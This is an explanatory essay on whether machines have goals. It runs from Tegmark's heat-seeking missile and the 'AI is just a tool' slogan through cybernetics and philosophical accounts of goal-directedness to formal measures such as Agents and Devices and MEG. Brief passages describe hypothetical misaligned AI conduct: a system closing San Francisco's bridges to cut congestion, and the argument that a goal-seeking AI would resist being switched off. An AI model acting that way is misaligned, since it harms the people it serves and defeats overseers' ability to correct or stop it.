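# Whether tools have built-in goals: the heat-seeking missile, the neutrality of technology and AI as "just a tool"

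## The missile example and the questions it raises

Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about whether tools and machines can have goals or values of their own. Since about 2015, the same disagreement has been part of the public argument over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people hold that a machine can have a goal in an everyday sense. One of their examples is the heat-seeking missile, which senses the heat of an aircraft's engine and steers towards it. Others hold that technology is neutral, meaning that a machine is an instrument and the goals and values belong to whoever builds or uses it. In arguments about AI, this view is usually shortened to "AI is just a tool".

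A person can believe both that a missile steers towards its target and that it is a mere instrument of the air force that fired it. As slogans, "tools have built-in goals" and "it's just a tool" contradict each other, but much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions about a machine as one.

### The institute's page

The missile appears in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from new technology. The page has no byline or date, but the *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which announced it, credits it to Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute. According to the newsletter, he made it for a talk at a conference in Berkeley that month. Some references call the page "AI Safety Myths", though the newsletter already used the present title.

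Tegmark discusses goals in a passage about what people wrongly fear from AI. He first argues that consciousness is beside the point, since it makes no difference to someone struck by a driverless car whether the car feels anything. He then rejects the belief that machines cannot have goals, writing that they obviously can "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior". His example is a heat-seeking missile, whose behavior is most simply explained as aiming to hit its target. He adds that a reader being chased by one would hardly exclaim "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!"

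This matters to his larger argument that the danger in advanced AI lies in competence rather than malice, because a very capable system with the wrong goal could do great harm without hating anybody. If only conscious beings could have goals, a sceptic could dismiss that worry at the start, but the narrow sense of "goal" doesn't require consciousness.

The chase itself is weaker evidence that the missile has a goal than the rest of the passage is. A person in the path of a rolling boulder would take no comfort from the thought that boulders lack goals, but nobody concludes that the boulder has one. Unlike the boulder, which a person can step out of the way of, the missile turns when its target turns, and it would do so whether or not anyone felt threatened.

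Tegmark (2017) reused the paragraph almost word for word in *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI, and added definitions that the web page lacks. The book defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", and having a goal as exhibiting such behaviour. In his example of a football match, Newton's laws and the force of the kick explain the ball's flight, but the player's behaviour is easiest to explain by saying that she is trying to score. By these definitions, the missile has a goal if aiming at a target is the easier explanation of its flight. Tegmark does not claim that his definitions are better than other people's, only that readers should know what he means. So a critic who replies that there is nobody inside the missile to want anything may agree with him about every fact and disagree only about the word "goal".

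Later in the book he returns to the missile and suggests that readers who still dislike the word "goal" may read "purpose" instead. This changes his claim more than he acknowledges, because he defines having a purpose as serving one's own goals or those of another, and a shovel meets that definition just as a missile does.

The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), published ten months before the myths page, addresses the rival slogan that AI is just a tool like any other and will do what people tell it to do. The FAQ grants that it likely will, but the builders of an advanced system give it a goal without spelling out how to reach it, and they cannot always predict the method it will use. The system may therefore reach the goal by means its builders would reject. In the FAQ's example, a system ordered to cut traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs could do so by closing the bridges from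 five to ten every morning, which would defeat the purpose of having roads.

Under that answer, the goal still comes from people, but the means of achieving it can come from a different source. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, the institute makes the much stronger claim that systems such as trading algorithms "literally have a mind of their own". The missile example does not support that claim, and the argument about bridges does not depend on it.

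### The opposite commonplace

In June 2016, two months before Tegmark's page, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published its own list of AI myths. It was worried that frightening stories would lead policymakers to hold back a useful technology. *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths* (2016) described AI systems as tools in the service of humans, "no different than shovels or tractors". The comparison groups together quite different tools. A shovel does nothing until somebody picks it up, but some modern tractors, which are still tools, use satellite guidance to hold a straight line across a field and steer back when the ground pushes them off it.

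An essay in The American Scholar maintains that a computer does nothing except "whatever we know how to order it to do". *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, rejects the description of present AI systems as goal-seeking. It says that a chess program has no goals and that the goal of winning is ours. This directly contradicts Tegmark's claim, at least in wording.

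These remarks reflect the neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts carry no moral values of their own and that only their uses can be good or bad. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder an innocent and another to peel an apple for someone who is starving. On this view, the knife is a mere instrument in both cases. Miller sets out the thesis in order to attack it, while other philosophers, including Joseph Pitt, defend it. Brey (2018), writing about how technology shapes society, describes a version that concerns effects instead of morals, on which technological products are neutral with respect to their consequences. He warns equally against that view and technological determinism, the idea that technology by itself fixes how a society develops. A product could be morally neutral without being neutral in its effects,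 if it pushed events in a predictable direction that was neither good nor bad.

None of these statements of neutrality is about whether a machine corrects its course. A defender of the thesis could agree with all of Tegmark's paragraph and still regard the missile as morally no different from the knife.

### Five words

Several of the terms in this argument have a loose everyday meaning and a narrower one, and people slide between the two.

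An *artefact* is an object that people make on purpose, normally to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard definition and traces it to Aristotle's contrast with things that exist by nature. A chair is an artefact, but the sawdust from making it is not, because the carpenter didn't produce the sawdust on purpose.

The *function* of an artefact is what it is for. An artefact can get its function from makers who design it for a task, from users who put it to a task, or from a history in which people kept copying it because it did something well. These sources can disagree. For example, makers design screwdrivers to turn screws, but many households use theirs mainly to open tins of paint.

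A *goal* is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed. The word is ambiguous, because it can mean something a person wants or merely an end state that a process keeps approaching. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* says that a well-known argument, that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, "trades on ambiguities in the concept of a 'goal'". From here on, *goal-directed behaviour* means behaviour that keeps tending towards one outcome and corrects for disturbances on the way. This is stricter than Tegmark's "goal-oriented behavior", which requires only that the behaviour be easier to explain by its effect than by its cause.

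An *intention* is the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing something or bringing something about, usually for a reason. The officer who fires a missile intends to destroy an aircraft. The missile can have a goal in Tegmark's narrow sense without intending anything.

*Value* here means moral value, whatever makes a thing or an outcome morally good or bad. A defender of neutrality accepts that a sharp knife is good as a knife. The dispute is over whether a knife, a gun or a piece of software could be morally good or bad because of its design.

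### Four questions about four objects

We can ask whether a gun, a clock, a thermostat or a homing missile behaves as if it had a goal, whose goal that is, whether the design embodies a value, and who is responsible for the result. In his paragraph on the missile, Tegmark answers the first question and leaves the other three open.

**Does it behave as if it had a goal?** The missile does, because it changes course when the aircraft changes course. So does the thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below the chosen temperature and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. A gun does not behave this way. If the target steps aside after the shot, the bullet carries on to where the target was. Writers disagree about clocks. Tegmark lists them, along with mousetraps and dishwashers, among the machines that people design to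 have goals. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in itself, but not a clock or a gun. If the test is whether a machine corrects its errors, the paper is right about an ordinary clock. When someone pushes its hands forward ten minutes, it runs ten minutes fast until somebody notices, whereas a clock that resets itself by radio signal goes back to the right time.

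Tegmark distinguishes goal-oriented design from goal-oriented behaviour. His example is a highway, which just sits there, but the easiest explanation of why it exists is that people built it to accomplish something. The distinction also applies to guns and ordinary clocks, which have goal-oriented design but not goal-oriented behaviour.

**Whose goal is it?** Goal-directed behaviour does not show whose goal a machine serves. A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts the same way whether the tenant chose the figure, the landlord locked it in, or nobody ever changed the factory setting. The gun has no goal-directed behaviour, yet it is usually easy to find out whose purpose it served. The web page describes the missile as a machine "whose goals are misaligned with yours", which is accurate for the person being chased but false for the person who fired it, since the weapon is doing what that person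 wanted. In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which repeats the missile paragraph, the institute separates autonomous weapons "in the hands of the wrong person" from systems that pursue a beneficial goal by destructive means. A missile fired at an enemy belongs in the first group, so although it is a good example of a machine with a goal, it is a poor example of one whose goal no longer matches what its owner wants.

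In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark raises the question of who owns a goal. He imagines you asking a household robot with no goals of its own for an Italian dinner. The robot looks up recipes, shops and cooks. Tegmark writes that the original goal was yours, but that the robot adopted it and then broke it down into subgoals "of its own", from paying the cashier to grating the Parmesan. The Utrecht group would dispute that adopting a goal is enough to make it the robot's.

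**Does the design carry a value?** A thermostat behaves as if it had a goal, but few people would call it morally good or bad for that reason. A gun shows no goal-directed behaviour, yet critics of neutrality commonly use it as an example. John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, wrote in 2017 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that guns may not kill people by themselves but make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. An opponent can answer that the likelihood still depends on what people choose to do with guns. This disagreement doesn't depend on whether machines can steer themselves. Danaher adds that autonomous weapons can kill by themselves, but that is a claim about behaviour, and drawing a conclusion about values from it requires a further argument.

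**Who is responsible for the result?** If a heat-seeking missile locks on to an airliner, investigators look for the people responsible. They ask who fired it, who identified the target, and whether the engineers should have foreseen the mistake. They would ask much the same about a gun that blew up in its owner's hand, and might hold the manufacturer responsible, even though the only goal anyone had in using the gun was the shooter's. Danaher points out that the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors and engineers of the harm their creations do. The thesis does not actually have that consequence. A firm that sells a knife with a handle that snaps is responsible for the injury even if knives are as neutral as Miller's example suggests. Likewise, a murderer is still guilty even if the gun embodied a value.

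In a passage quoted in Decoherency's *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues that people are responsible for what AI systems do because the goals of some human agent can always explain why a computer follows any goals at all. The conclusion may well be right, but the premise is not enough to support it. A soldier who carries out an order is following a goal that came from his commander, and a court may still convict him. Something else must separate him from the missile, such as his ability to understand the order and refuse it. Boden suggests another difference in *Robot says*, whose subtitle declares that computers cannot have "needs, cravings or desires". This claim would bear on blame even if nobody knew where the machines' goals had come from.

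## How a homing missile corrects its course, and why this was called purpose

A heat-seeking missile can follow an aircraft without any of the needs, cravings or desires that Boden denies to computers. A sensor in its nose finds the direction of a heat source. The difference between that direction and the missile's heading is the error, and the fins turn the missile to reduce it. The sensor then takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

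Engineers call this *negative feedback*, meaning control that measures the distance from a target state and acts to reduce it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains it with a toilet tank. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead of reducing it. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, every sound comes back louder until the system howls.

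A little arithmetic shows how correction can succeed or fail. Suppose that the missile is pointing 16 degrees away from a source of heat that stays still, and let k be the fraction of the error that each correction removes. Then:

next error = (1 − k) × present error

With k = 0.5, each correction halves the error, which goes from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1. With k = 1, a single correction removes it. If k is larger than 1, the missile turns too far and the error changes sign, because the heat is now on its other side, but the error still shrinks with each correction as long as k is below 2. With k = 2.5, the missile turns toward the heat every time but overshoots so far that each error is 1.5 times as large as the last, so 16 becomes −24, then 36, then −54.

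A moving target adds new error between readings. If the aircraft moves 3 degrees further round each time, a missile with k = 0.5 settles 6 degrees behind it, because each correction only makes up for the latest movement. The missile would do better to aim at where the aircraft will be.

### The 1943 paper

Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and the three came to think that machines and animals used the same principle of control. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

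Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying objects by their inputs and outputs, ignoring how the objects work inside. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then divided it step by step. Each row of the table after the first divides only the kind of behaviour in the middle column of the row above.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active: a torpedo under its own power | Passive: a stone that someone throws |
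| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: lifting a glass to drink | Random: shooting a gun in no particular direction |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour on the way? | Feedback: a torpedo steering towards a ship | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object allow for where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running to cut off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

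"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism tends towards such a condition, and is called "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking the target is part of how it works. The paper excludes guns, which work just as well when fired at random, and clocks, whose movement has no final condition. By this reasoning, a heat-seeking missile is intrinsically purposeful too.

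In an older philosophical sense, a purpose is "intrinsic" if it comes from the thing itself and "extrinsic" if a maker or user supplied it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics lost this distinction. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already made the same complaint by distinguishing between serving a purpose and carrying one out.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" takes its idea of purpose from deliberate human action and applies the word to a torpedo too. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses to bring it to her mouth, but not which muscles to contract or by how much. The paper also proposes that the comparison with machines could help to explain an illness. It describes a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back and overshoots again by more, as in the series with k = 2.5. Patients with disease of the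 cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, have steady hands at rest. When one of them lifts a glass, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. A homing missile avoids this problem because its fins move in response to the heat reaching its sensor at that moment, not to a future collision that may never happen.

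### Taylor's weighted roulette wheel

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, together with a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and Taylor's rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor objected that the original paper's definitions were far too broad. Under them, he argued, a perfectly still object would count as behaving if other things moved around it.

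Two of his examples, which Nahas recounts, are stronger objections to the 1943 definition. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, the wheel will tend to stop at the same place. If a clock breaks down at midnight on 1 January, it stops exactly at the new year. Both have reached a final condition with a definite correlation to something else, so by that definition both would have become purposeful.

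The paper also says that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal, at some time, to direct it. This answers the clock example, because no signal from midnight made the clock stop. But the paper blurs the requirement by counting the snake's strike as purposeful, although nothing from the frog can alter the strike once it has begun. Nahas reconciles the two statements by interpreting the frog's signal as starting the strike but not guiding it.

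Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded the point about the roulette wheel. They enlarged their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. The 1943 classification had allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful, which excluded objects that move only because something pushes or pulls them. Without that restriction, an enormous number of ordinary objects could qualify as purposeful.

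They held that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", so they did not want to restore the boundary by looking inside the object. Their reply, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, describes a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering instead of a human being.

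In the rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he had not said what he meant by purpose, and he explained it in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. A missile has no desires or beliefs unless the words are stretched much further than that. Taylor also argued that it is hard to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. His definition of purpose largely reserves the word for creatures with minds, and the other side could reject it. But even someone who accepts that machines have goals still faces the difficulty of identifying them.

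### The pendulum and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff, a systems theorist, and Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia, tried to describe the behaviour more exactly, in terms of plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as *plastic* if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and as *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course. A falcon meets both definitions, because it can begin its hunt from anywhere in a field and changes direction when its prey does. A heat-seeking missile meets both as well.

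A marble in a bowl also passes this test. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if knocked away. A pendulum also returns to its resting position after a gust of wind, and its swing follows the same rule as the missile's error. If it loses a fifth of its swing on every pass, then k = 1.8, and it goes from 16 degrees on one side to 12.8 on the other and back to 10.24. Yet few people would say that a pendulum is trying to hang straight down.

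Nagel refused to accept that marbles have goals, because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. He knew that people had drawn the line differently in the past. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes his example of physics before Newton, when scholars regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because each was moving to its natural place. Nagel left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

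To fix this, he required that the variables controlling a goal-directed system be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. His example is the governor that James Watt invented in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. Two metal balls on arms spin around a shaft and swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, no law of nature ties the position of its arms to the engine's speed. Together they keep the speed steady only because somebody has connected them in a particular way.

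The missile passes this test too, because if its sensor were disconnected from its fins, the fins could be at any angle whatever the direction of the heat. A simple pendulum fails it because the law of gravity determines how strongly the bob tends to return from each position.

Bedau tries six versions of the independence condition, including some that Nagel did not propose, and finds none that works. If the condition requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length while gravity pulls on the bob. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. Requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes too much, including the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water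 into it, but each responds only to the blood and not to the other. A further version requires that the link between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. Bedau names a guided missile among the systems that meet this requirement, but then designs a pendulum that also meets it by making the length of its rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

He also rejects the version that Nagel illustrated with the governor. If someone shatters the bowl, he says, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so its behaviour depends on how the system is put together, just as the engine's does. He seems to overlook a difference between the two systems. A mechanic can disconnect a governor from a valve, or a sensor from a set of fins, and leave every part in working order. There is no such connection to undo between the marble and the bowl, because the slope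 that the marble rolls up also sends it back.

A defender of Nagel could therefore require a goal-directed object to have one part that registers the distance from the target state and another that acts on what the first registers. The missile meets this requirement, unlike the marble, which has neither part. But an observer would then have to look inside an object to see whether it qualified, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to recognise purpose from the act alone.

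### Missing targets and decoy flares

The 1943 definition describes a goal as a relation to another object or event, which is a problem when no such object exists. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose argument Tugby reports, imagined a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. A missile fired into an empty sky raises the same problem.

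Tugby shows that we can't explain what it means for the cat to be waiting for a mouse just by saying that it would have chased one that came out. The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, but that doesn't mean it was waiting for cream. And if its owner had offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, it might have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Saying that the cat would chase the mouse "unless something interferes" makes the claim empty if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse.

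Tugby compares this with attempts to define properties such as fragility by what a thing would do if struck. Those attempts faced the same kinds of counterexample, and some philosophers concluded that such properties are real features of things that can't be reduced to statements about what would happen. Tugby explores the possibility that being goal-directed is a real property of this kind, which would explain what a system would do.

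The missile is an easier case than the cat because it has a much smaller range of responses. An engineer can test these by moving a hot lamp in front of the sensor and watching the fins. The missile in the empty sky would have followed a source of heat, but it never met one. The badly adjusted missile with k = 2.5 is a harder case because it would miss every target. But its fins always turn it towards the heat, so the direction of its corrections is better evidence of its goal than where it ends up.

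The lamp test also shows that the missile follows heat, although its builders wanted it to follow aircraft. A pilot can exploit the difference by releasing a flare, a decoy that burns hot enough to draw the missile away from the engine. We could say that the missile's goal was the aircraft and it failed, or that its goal was a source of heat and it succeeded. Both descriptions fit the same flight path, so we cannot tell which is right by watching the flight.

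A simple heat-seeker would follow a bonfire and ignore a glider with no engine, which suggests that its goal is heat rather than aircraft. Okasha discusses a similar biological example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Certain freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright said that their goal was to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that a goal and a function can differ in this way. The missile can then have heat as its goal and the destruction of aircraft as its function, so hitting the flare achieves its goal without fulfilling its function.

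This way of speaking separates the two facts but doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. The missile's behaviour fits the goal "keep the hot spot in the middle of the sensor's view" as well as it fits "reach the source of heat". Anyone who says the aircraft is the real goal has to appeal to what the designers or the crew intended. Tugby notes that theorists such as Nagel can't do this, because they set out to explain goals without relying on anything like an intention. Taylor's charge of 1950 has some force here. Behaviour can show that the missile is homing on something, but it doesn't determine a single correct description of that thing.

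### A benefit, a field or an inner state

Bedau concludes that no amount of extra machinery will turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system. He thinks the missing element is a benefit. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone. The same movement becomes part of a goal-directed system if people use the marble and bowl to check whether a table is steady, or if an animal has an organ built like that to help it balance.

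He calls something "good" if it promotes the interests of a person, animal or plant, as water does for a plant. It doesn't have to be right or just, so a missile could pass his test even if making it was a terrible thing to do.

The missile passes Bedau's test if hitting its target benefits the people who fired it. By the same test, its goal is the aircraft rather than the flare, because the people who fired it gain nothing when it destroys a flare. But if a crew fires at one of its own side's aircraft by mistake, the missile turns exactly as it would have turned towards an enemy, even though hitting the aircraft benefits nobody on the crew's side. Bedau could answer that the test concerns benefits under normal conditions, which he mentions when he describes the animal's balancing organ. Even so, the benefit helps explain why people build and fire missiles, while the missile's turns depend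 on its sensor and fins.

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke, looks outside the system for a different reason. In his view, set out on Duke University's web page *Teleology*, every goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the target ship. The torpedo can start anywhere in the field, which accounts for plasticity, and the field directs it back wherever it strays, which accounts for persistence. The torpedo must also be free enough to stray, or there would be nothing to correct.

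A heat-seeking missile fits this description well, with heat in place of sound. A flare produces its own heat, so a missile that turns towards it is still following a field. In an empty sky there is no such field to direct the missile. McShea's account rightly treats homing as dependent on the surroundings as well as the machine. On its own, however, it still counts the marble as goal-directed, since gravity and the bowl surround the marble and return it to the same point. The field also can't fully explain the missile's flight, because a missile with a broken sensor could pass through the same heat without turning.

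Okasha thinks the attempt to define goal-directedness by outward behaviour has failed, because no version excludes the marble, identifies a single goal and also allows for goals that are never reached. He sees two ways forward. The first is to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The system compares this state with its actual situation and changes the situation to match. The missile does something close to this, because its design fixes a reference position, with the heat straight ahead, and it corrects any departure from it. It is disputable whether this setting represents anything, and Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have inner representations. If the setting does represent something, it represents a direction, and nothing in the missile represents an aircraft.

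The alternative, according to Okasha, is that people project goals onto the world. He cites psychological studies suggesting that people tend, from an early age, to see purpose where there is none. A tadpole's growth into a frog, a salmon's journey home and the working of an engine may have little in common except that they all remind us of someone pursuing an aim. Calling them goal-directed might still be useful, as Dennett's intentional stance would allow, even if they are not a single kind of process. But the missile would still differ from the bullet, because only the missile corrects its course, however an onlooker interprets it.

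## Testing whether a goal is the best explanation

Even if people project goals onto the world, some of those goals help them predict what will happen and others don't. Tegmark relies on this kind of usefulness when he writes, on his page for the Future of Life Institute, that the missile's behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". That claim only makes sense as a comparison with other explanations, and he doesn't name any there. The goal is obviously more economical than tracking every particle in the missile, but it isn't obviously shorter or better than "the fins turn the missile towards the heat".

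### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what an object will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to what the object is made of and what is acting on it. A cook does roughly this when she expects a pot to burn if she leaves it on the stove. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the object has a certain design and will work as it should. People can therefore predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the assumption fails and the observer has to go back to physics.

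An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this with one another constantly. In one of Dennett's examples, a listener overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner. She asks them to pick up some wine. The listener can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. An observer using physics alone would have to calculate the movements of every vehicle on the route to predict the same thing.

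Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively using the intentional stance really does have beliefs. This seems to include far too much, since even a lectern behaves as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds nothing to what we could already predict. We knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

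The thermostat is Dennett's borderline case. We can correctly predict what it will do by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to talk like that. Nothing in the mechanism ties it to heat either, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Dennett then imagines improving it with an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that it could do, until its inner states could hardly be about anything except heating that room. He thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world.

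The mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI safety* (2026), shows what the simple thermostat lacks. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it chills the room, because the colder the room gets, the more it calls for the machine that is cooling it. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" gives the wrong prediction here, while "below 20 degrees, it switches on" gives the right one. (Kenton and colleagues have built a test for agents around changes of this kind.)

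The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), proposes a "unity condition" that would stop us from attributing goals to things as simple as thermostats. We may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. Another animal might dig, climb or give chase in response to different sights and smells, and these occasions share only that each offers a way of getting food. Explaining its behaviour by that goal then reveals a pattern that no single rule would. Bennett adds that his condition depends on how complex the behaviour is, not on whether an animal or an artefact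 produces it.

### The agent-or-device calculation

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between explanations into a calculation. An observer describes a system as a *device* by giving a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", and as an *agent* by naming what it is trying to achieve and working out which outputs would achieve it best. The paper deliberately leaves out the design stance, so a rule counts as a device description whether or not an engineer wrote it.

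The method compares how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour that the observer has seen. *Md* is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and *Mg* is the average over all the candidate goals. If the observer begins by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

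P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

For example, suppose that an object on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and there are four balloons that it might be trying to reach. An observer sees it move right ten times, always in the same context, meaning that what is in front of it and its previous move are the same each time. For a single context with four possible moves, the device formula is:

Md = 3! × (a! × b! × c! × d!) / (T + 3)!

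Here T is the total number of moves, and a, b, c and d are the numbers of moves in each direction. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1. Ten moves to the right give 3! × 10! / 13!, which is 6/1716, or about 0.0035. In effect, the observer starts with no idea of the rule and gives the first move to the right a chance of 1 in 4. The chance rises to 2 in 5 for the second move, 3 in 6 for the third, and so on up to 10 in 13 for the tenth. Multiplying these chances together gives the same 6/1716.

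On the agent side, the observer doesn't need to learn which way the object tends to move, because the position of the balloon settles which move is best. What the observer has to learn is how often the object makes mistakes. If moving right is the only best move towards the red balloon every time, the chance of seeing the best move starts at 1 in 2, rises to 2 in 3 and ends at 10 in 11. The product is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four equally likely goals, and if moving right is never best for the other three, they add almost nothing. Mg is therefore about 1/44, and:

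P(agent) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 6/1716) ≈ 0.87

Now suppose the balloons are placed so that moving right is never the best move towards any of them. Every move is then a mistake, and the observer must also guess which of three possible mistakes comes next. Mg falls to 1/11 × (1/3)¹⁰, about 1.5 in a million, and P(agent) falls to about 0.0004. The object makes the same ten moves in both cases, and only the positions of the balloons differ.

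The figure of 0.87 also depends on how many goals the observer considers. If only one of N candidate goals fits, these formulas make P(agent) about 26 / (26 + N). With 26 balloons the two descriptions are equally likely, and with a thousand the probability of an agent is under 3 per cent. An observer willing to consider any goal therefore needs far more evidence before settling on one. In the general version of the method, Orseau and colleagues propose giving complicated descriptions less weight, for instance by halving the weight for every extra bit of length.

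They tested the method on paths they made by steering an object by hand. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under a description, so a lower score means a better description.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight until it meets a wall, then turning | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
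| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 moves when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random 100 times | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

An object can evidently be inefficient and still look like an agent. It can also change goals and still look like an agent, but only if the method allows occasional changes of goal, as the version used for the fifth result does. Without that allowance, the agent score for the same path is 92.14 and the device description is better. No rule describes the random path well, but the method classifies it as a device because there is no third option.

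The result for walls is less convincing than it looks, because the calculation never compared the goal of avoiding walls with a simple rule. The only goals in the experiment were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues nevertheless remark that one might be tempted to say that the object "wants to avoid walls", and that it no longer seems like an agent once we describe it by a simple rule.

Their informal examples show more clearly when each description is useful. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws give directly. At the other extreme, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo has a policy network that can choose a strong move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is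 short and predicts a good deal. They place the thermostat on the "knife edge" between the two, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal instead of sorting objects into agents and devices. It defines its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. The observer picks one variable as the decision and another as the outcome the system might be pursuing. The observer can calculate the score without a complete diagram, but must be able to try out different ways of behaving in the same surroundings.

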